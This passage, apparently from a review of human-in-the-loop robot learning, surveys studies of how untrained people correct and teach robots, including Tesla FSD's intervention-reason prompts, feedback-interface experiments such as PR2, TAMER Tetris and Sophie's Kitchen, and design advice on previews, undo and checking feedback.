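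Smith and colleagues report Bayes factors, which show how much more likely the data are if the two methods differ than if they don't. They count values above 3 as evidence of a difference, values below a third as evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive:

| Measure | Bayes factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken in successful runs | 13.3 | Shorter with shared control |
| Steps spent intervening | 20.5 | Fewer with shared control |
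| Knew when the robot needed correcting | 0.43 | Inconclusive |
| Was willing to intervene | 0.60 | Inconclusive |
| Workload | 0.54 | Inconclusive |
| Felt that control was smooth | 0.26 | Evidence against a difference |

The researchers had thought that seeing the robot's movements during a correction might help people decide when to start and stop, but the study neither supports nor rules this out. Participants' answers about knowing when to correct also reflected only their own impressions, and the novices who supervised a tunnel robot for Jiang and colleagues were confident even though their help was less effective. BlenDAgger's records of when people actually stepped in were inconclusive too.

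Policies retrained on the newcomers' shared-control corrections improved on both tasks. Retraining on their full takeovers reduced success at scooping almonds to zero, which was worse than not retraining at all. Shared control did better than full takeover in three of four comparisons, but the newcomers' corrections produced smaller gains than the researchers' own.

There was no time to retrain the robot during each two-hour session, so the second version of the policy had already learned from a round of expert corrections. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when newcomers correct a robot that has learned only from other newcomers. Their mistakes might build up over several rounds, or a better robot might make their job easier.

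### What drivers are asked after taking over

Driver-assistance systems have brought takeovers to the general public. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. According to the Model Y manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, drivers can override the system at any time if they are "uncomfortable or uncertain" about what it is about to do. A takeover is therefore weak evidence of an error, since a nervous driver may interrupt a manoeuvre that would have gone well.

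In 2023 Tesla began inviting drivers to explain why they had taken over. According to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11*, a card appeared on the screen with the question "What Happened?" and an option to record a voice message. Drivers could ignore it. In the release notes for an April 2026 update, reproduced in TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD v14.3.2 is now rolling out* (2026), Tesla asks drivers to help by "selecting an intervention reason on the main screen after taking over".

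Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'* reports that the new question had no dismiss button. Drivers had to choose Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or leave a voice message. Some said they tapped an option at random because none fitted. Others objected that the question appeared just when they needed to look at the road. Tesla soon made the question smaller, and a tester quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) liked being able to answer it later. Malik's *Tesla Closes Loophole That Let Drivers Skip FSD Disengagement Feedback* reports that drivers could also clear the question with an empty voice message until Tesla prevented this.

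The four answers overlap. "Navigation" points to a cause, "Critical" describes how serious the problem was, and the other two are about the driver's feelings. A writer for Teslarati took over when the car signalled an illegal left turn across several lanes, and filed this navigation error as "Critical". Another driver could reasonably have chosen another label, and software that took the labels literally would then treat the same fault as two different problems.

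No published result shows what effect drivers' answers have had on the software. The April release notes list reinforcement learning and difficult examples collected from customers' cars as sources of improvement, but not the reasons drivers selected. Electrek's writer saw some problems improve after reporting them, but Tesla might have fixed them anyway. Tesla could test the effect by training one version of the software with the answers and one without, then comparing how they drive.

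According to later release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, drivers can see their longest streak without an intervention. A driver who wants to protect a streak has a reason to hesitate before taking over, so takeovers could come later and be a less useful signal of when the car is going wrong.

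## What a feedback interface needs if its users have no training

Some Tesla drivers may have known exactly why they had taken over, but none of the options on the screen fitted. Feedback quality depends on the interface as well as the person, so designers benefit from knowing how people tend to teach.

In 2009, Knox and colleagues put forward six conjectures about how people train an agent by approval. They argued for each one but had not tested any of them experimentally. Other experiments bear on all six:

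| Conjecture | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Trainers judge an action by its long-term effects, so a press is a direct label for that action | Mixed. People training a bowling agent tended to wait until the pins fell |
| The credit for a press should follow people's reaction times | Mixed. The bowling trainers pressed two to four seconds after the action that mattered, much later than reaction times suggest |
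| Trainers raise their standards as the agent improves | Supported. Online workers praised a step by a virtual dog that had behaved badly and criticised the same step by a better dog |
| Approval is about actions, not about situations alone | Mixed. HuGE learned from people's comparisons of situations |
| Software should keep the trainer's signal apart from the task's own reward | Mixed. Q-OIL did well by separating them, and GUIDE by adding them together |
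| Trainers also respond to what they expect the agent to do next | Supported. Players of Sophie's Kitchen rewarded objects the robot had not yet touched |

Whether people's approval is about actions or situations affects what an interface should ask. When Knox and colleagues built an agent that modelled approval of situations alone, it learned nothing appreciable. The trainer's presses would have had to put all the situations in the right order, and even ten situations have 3.6 million possible orders. If approval is about actions, the presses only have to rank the best action highest in each situation. HuGE can tolerate an imperfect order because people's answers only guide its exploration.

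All six conjectures are about approval and disapproval. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked how people would teach if they could do it any way they liked. Thirty-four online participants watched a simulated cleaning robot learn to find dirt without breaking vases, and a simulated arm learn to push a box of medication to a patient. They saw each robot early, midway and late in its training, and each time wrote how they would help it learn. The researchers sorted the 204 answers into a framework called TOSS, short for triggers (what prompts people to teach), objectives (what they want to achieve), signals (how they communicate it) and strategies (how they approach teaching as a whole).

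Some participants compared the robot with its own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), a standard that rises as the robot improves, while others compared it with the task ("it fails to even touch the box"), which is a fixed standard. A single "good" button can't show which standard a person is using, but an interface could ask separately whether the robot has improved and whether it is good enough. The study shows what people want to say, but nobody in it taught a robot, so it doesn't show whether their feedback would help.

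### Ask about behaviour people can see

People without training can see that a robot arm overshoots its target, but few could say how large the penalty for overshooting should be. Knox and colleagues warn that if software adds a trainer's approval to the task's own reward, someone has to decide how much each button press counts. Trainers could do this only if they understood the reward function, which would exclude people without technical expertise.

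The evidence for asking about visible events is indirect. People's estimates of a robot's progress varied less than their general scores, and a lay person's rule about carpets worked better than a penalty the researchers chose. Neither experiment asked lay people to set a parameter.

People sometimes want to change the machine itself. One participant in the study by Hilpert and colleagues suggested "slowing the arm down, maybe taking away its sideways movements". Taken literally, this could leave the arm unable to line up with a box that isn't straight ahead. It is still a useful complaint about erratic movement, and software could treat it as one.

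### Let people judge and guide separately

The participants' suggestions included five kinds of signal:

- **Evaluative feedback:** praise when the robot turns towards the dirt.
- **Corrective advice:** a change to what it has just done, such as turning the other way next time.
- **Demonstration:** an example of the whole movement.
- **Information:** a map showing the dirt and the furniture.
- **Withholding:** a deliberate decision to leave the robot alone.

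Separate buttons for judging and guiding have the best experimental support of any requirement here. When players of Sophie's Kitchen could point out what to do next, the robot needed fewer than half as many actions to learn the task. Knox and colleagues give the example of an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake because of what the dog seems about to do. Software that applies the shout only to past actions will wrongly learn that staring is bad, and Knox and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide feedback between past and future actions. Separate buttons avoid this problem because the person shows which kind of feedback they are giving.

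Choosing not to act is easy to overlook because it looks like inactivity. The software that a fitness instructor trained for the robot Pepper had no "do nothing" action. An explicit option to leave things as they are might have made the robot less talkative, but the experiment did not test this.

Every extra option gives people more to learn and more to decide while the robot is moving. A good-or-bad answer is easy to give but carries at most one bit of information. A score from 0 to 10 can carry up to about 3.5 bits (log₂ 11), but only if people use the scale consistently. In the green-button experiment by Yu and colleagues, scores became more useful than yes-or-no answers only after software had adjusted for each person's habits.

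A reasonable compromise is to let users give the simple judgement at any time and more detailed feedback when something goes wrong. People who watched the salad-making robot tended to follow this pattern on their own, though that experiment did not test whether their instructions would improve learning.

### Show enough of the event, and explain the display

People can't judge things that are hidden from them, such as the force of a robot's tool on a patient's arm, and an extra display helps only if they understand it. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues tested this in *Why robots should be technical* (2020) by showing 122 online participants in the United States recordings of a person teaching a robot the names of objects.

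After a lesson that went well, they saw three that failed, each because of a mistake by the teacher:

- The teacher held up a cup with its printed marker turned away from the camera. The robot recognised objects only by these markers.
- The teacher said "It is a cup", but the software accepted only "This is a cup".
- The teacher named the cup before showing it, although the robot expected to see it first.

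One group of participants first watched an instruction video about the robot's camera, microphone and software. A second group saw a display beside the recordings, with coloured boxes around the markers, a chat window showing the speech the robot had recognised, and an icon for the robot's current step. A third group had both the video and the display, and a fourth had neither. All four groups tried to explain each failure.

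Neither the video nor the display significantly improved people's explanations on its own, but people who got the two together explained significantly more failures than any other group (p < 0.005 for each comparison). The display alone seemed to make two of the failures harder to explain than having no help did, but those differences could easily be due to chance. A red speech bubble doesn't help much if the user doesn't know that the robot accepts only certain phrases.

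The usual advice to make robots behave like people may make it harder for users to work out why a robot failed. Another person would understand "It is a cup", so someone who thinks of the robot as a person has no reason to suspect that the sentence caused the failure. In the study by Hindemith and colleagues, participants who explained all three failures rated the robot as less humanlike than those who explained none, and found it easier to use than those who explained one or none. General interest in technology made no significant difference to how many failures participants could explain.

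The marker mistake was much easier to explain than the other two, and most people who explained it said they had noticed it in the failed lesson itself. To explain the other two mistakes, people relied more on their memory of the successful lesson. An interface could make that comparison easier by showing a successful run beside the failed one. The experiment can't show how much this would help, because everyone had seen the successful lesson. It also measured only whether people found the cause, not whether they could then teach the robot better.

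### Teach the interface briefly

A short video can be enough to get people started, as Cakmak and Takayama found in *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*. They left 30 people aged 19 to 70 alone with PR2, a two-armed robot. People programmed it by pushing its arms into a series of poses and using spoken commands such as "save pose" and "execute skill". Everyone had a one-page manual. Ten also had a written tutorial, and another ten had a video of just over three and a half minutes.

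The tasks were to move a pill bottle across a table, fetch it from a shelf, pass it from one robot hand to the other and fold a towel. People could call the experimenter if they got stuck.

| Materials | Succeeded at each task, in order (out of 10) | People who called for help | Average time on the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 7, 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 12 minutes |
| Manual and tutorial | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 5 minutes |
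| Manual and video | 10, 10, 9, 9 | 1 | 4 minutes |

All ten people given the video watched the whole thing, but only two of the ten given the tutorial finished it. The tutorial was also written as if the robot would understand every command. When the robot misheard one, people often went on to the next step anyway, and some saved poses before the robot had created a skill to store them in.

The video did not save time overall. People with the video spent about 25 minutes programming, compared with 31 for those with only the manual, but they also spent almost six minutes watching it. The video's example, a wave of the arm, prepared people well for the first task but less well for the harder ones. People with only the manual learned by trial and error, and took less time on each of the next two tasks even though these were harder. A designer should therefore provide a video to show what is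 possible, a manual for looking things up and a safe place to make mistakes.

Participants had trouble with the wording of commands, and no training material fully prevented this. Most participants at some point said "release right hand" to make the robot let go of an object, but "release" was the command for loosening an arm. Cakmak and Takayama later changed that command to "relax". The robot also used names such as "skill two" in its own speech, so people said "execute skill two", which it did not understand. An interface should accept the words it teaches people to use.

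### Show what the robot has understood

Someone who can see what a robot has learned can stop repeating those lessons, but the display can also change what people are trying to achieve. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues asked 51 people to train a Tetris agent over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. Some had a background in AI and others knew little about computer science.

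One group saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game. Another saw a bar for the agent's uncertainty about each move, which the software calculated as

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances between the current board and the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback. If these are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 17.5. Once the trainer presses a key, the current board itself counts as one with feedback, so the distances become 0, 10 and 20 and the bar falls to 6. It falls by the same amount whether the trainer presses "good" or "bad", and whether or not the press is right.

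| Display | People | Key presses, compared with no display | Training time, compared with no display | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | 927 |
| Performance | 16 | +165% | +220% | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | +390% | +128% | 645 |

Both displays made people train longer and give more feedback, but those who gave the most produced the worst agents on average. With so few trainers, the differences in the agents' scores were not statistically significant, so it is plausible but not established that the uncertainty display does harm.

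Looking for an explanation in the same data, Li, Whiteson and colleagues report in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* that people who saw the uncertainty bar gave feedback on a wider range of boards than the others did after the first few hundred moves. They suspected that these people were pressing keys just to lower the bar, even when they had no opinion about the move.

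To test this, they took the records of trainers who had seen no display and added random presses at moments when those trainers had pressed nothing. When they did this at a quarter of these moments, agents trained on the records were about as weak as those from the uncertainty group. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that people pressed at random.

Li and colleagues sum up the lesson with the management saying "you get what you measure". By that logic, a display should show the result the user cares about. Tesla's count of the longest streak without an intervention could lead users to pursue a longer streak instead of that result.

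Showing uncertainty can still be worthwhile if it directs people to a particular decision. Sophie, the robot cook, glanced at the objects it was choosing between, so players could see what the choice was, whereas the Tetris bar showed only that feedback was scarce. According to Li and colleagues, the glances made guidance less redundant but did not further improve the robot's learning.

A robot can also show its estimate of what the person wants. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 25 people recruited on a university campus, who steered a robot arm with a game controller while software guessed which object they were aiming for and helped move the arm towards it. They put groceries on two shelves in one task and sorted recycling from a cluttered table in the other.

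Everyone tried the assistance with no feedback about the robot's guess and with four kinds of feedback. A screen could mark the most likely object with a box, or mark every object and add a colour and a confidence score. A voice could name the most likely object whenever the guess changed, or read out the confidence for each likely object. The software guessed the same way throughout.

All four displays significantly increased the share of time in which the robot's guess matched the person's goal, and reduced how often the guess changed. The detailed displays did no better than the simple ones. People's favourites depended on the task:

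| Favourite | Groceries | Recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the likeliest object | 24% | 48% |
| Boxes and confidence for all objects | 52% | 16% |
| Voice naming the likeliest object | 12% | 16% |
| Voice giving confidence for likely objects | 0% | 8% |
| No display, with or without assistance | 12% | 12% |

One participant liked the confidence scores in the grocery task but said of the recycling task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Another found that the detailed voice kept them from concentrating. Only the single box significantly increased trust, and only in the recycling task. Because participants were steering the robot rather than teaching it, the study doesn't show whether the displays would improve learning. It does suggest starting with the robot's best guess and letting people ask for more detail.

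### Let people preview and undo

Spoken commands made undo especially valuable for PR2's users. When the robot misheard a command and deleted every pose in a skill, people who didn't know about undo started again, often visibly frustrated. Those who had seen the video used undo 4.2 times on average, compared with 1.8 in each of the other groups. This may partly explain their greater success, but undo was available to everyone, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the video.

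The undo experiment in Sophie's Kitchen, where reversing an action led to fewer failed attempts, is a more direct test. But reversing an action, such as by putting an egg back on the table, doesn't remove what was learned from feedback. PR2 stored each skill as a list of poses, so software could restore the previous list. A learned policy has no such list, and one mistaken press may have influenced many later choices. To undo that press, the software would have to save earlier versions of the policy or retrain it without the mistaken feedback.

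Previews let people object before the robot acts. Knox and colleagues thought that an agent could learn more from its trainer if it showed its plans, but left this to future work. The classroom tutor's supervisor had such a preview, but it sometimes gave her too little time to judge a suggestion. A preview therefore needs to stay on the screen long enough for someone to judge the planned action. This is easier when a robot is about to fold a towel than when it is about to drop a cup.

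### Keep a change from spreading

A correction may fix one fault but disrupt behaviour the person was happy with. In the test of FLEX, people reported less of this disruption than with a method that could only add features. A user can still overlook a side effect that appears only in another room or with another object, and a new rule may conflict with an old one.

FLEX's participants could compare the robot's movement with a recording of the ideal one, but a person at home has no such recording. An interface could instead keep a few earlier runs that the user had approved and, after each correction, show the user any that would now turn out differently. The user would only have to say whether each change was welcome. This would combine a preview with a check for side effects, but it is an untested suggestion.

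### Check feedback before acting on it

The simplest check is for the robot to tell people what it has understood. If the PR2 robot received a command before it had a skill to work on, it replied "No skills created yet". Of 14 participants who heard this, ten gave the command to create a skill within ten seconds. A less precise reply caused confusion. PR2 said "Right arm holding" even when the arm was already stiff, and one participant programmed the whole first task by forcing the stiff arm into place. Cakmak and Takayama changed the reply to "Right arm already holding".

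Software also has to allow for how individual people respond. Knox and colleagues suggested measuring each trainer's reaction time in a short search task beforehand and using it to adjust the credit for presses. They did not test this, and it would not capture most of the bowling trainers' delay, which came from waiting for the result. An interface could ask people whether they are judging the movement or its outcome.

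Other checks look for answers that are probably wrong, for example by comparing them with other people's. But an unusual answer may come from the only person who noticed a fault, or from someone who wants something different from everyone else, so asking that person to confirm it is safer than discarding it. Confirming every answer would be tiresome, so the robot could ask only when an answer contradicts what the same person said before or would change a large part of the robot's behaviour.
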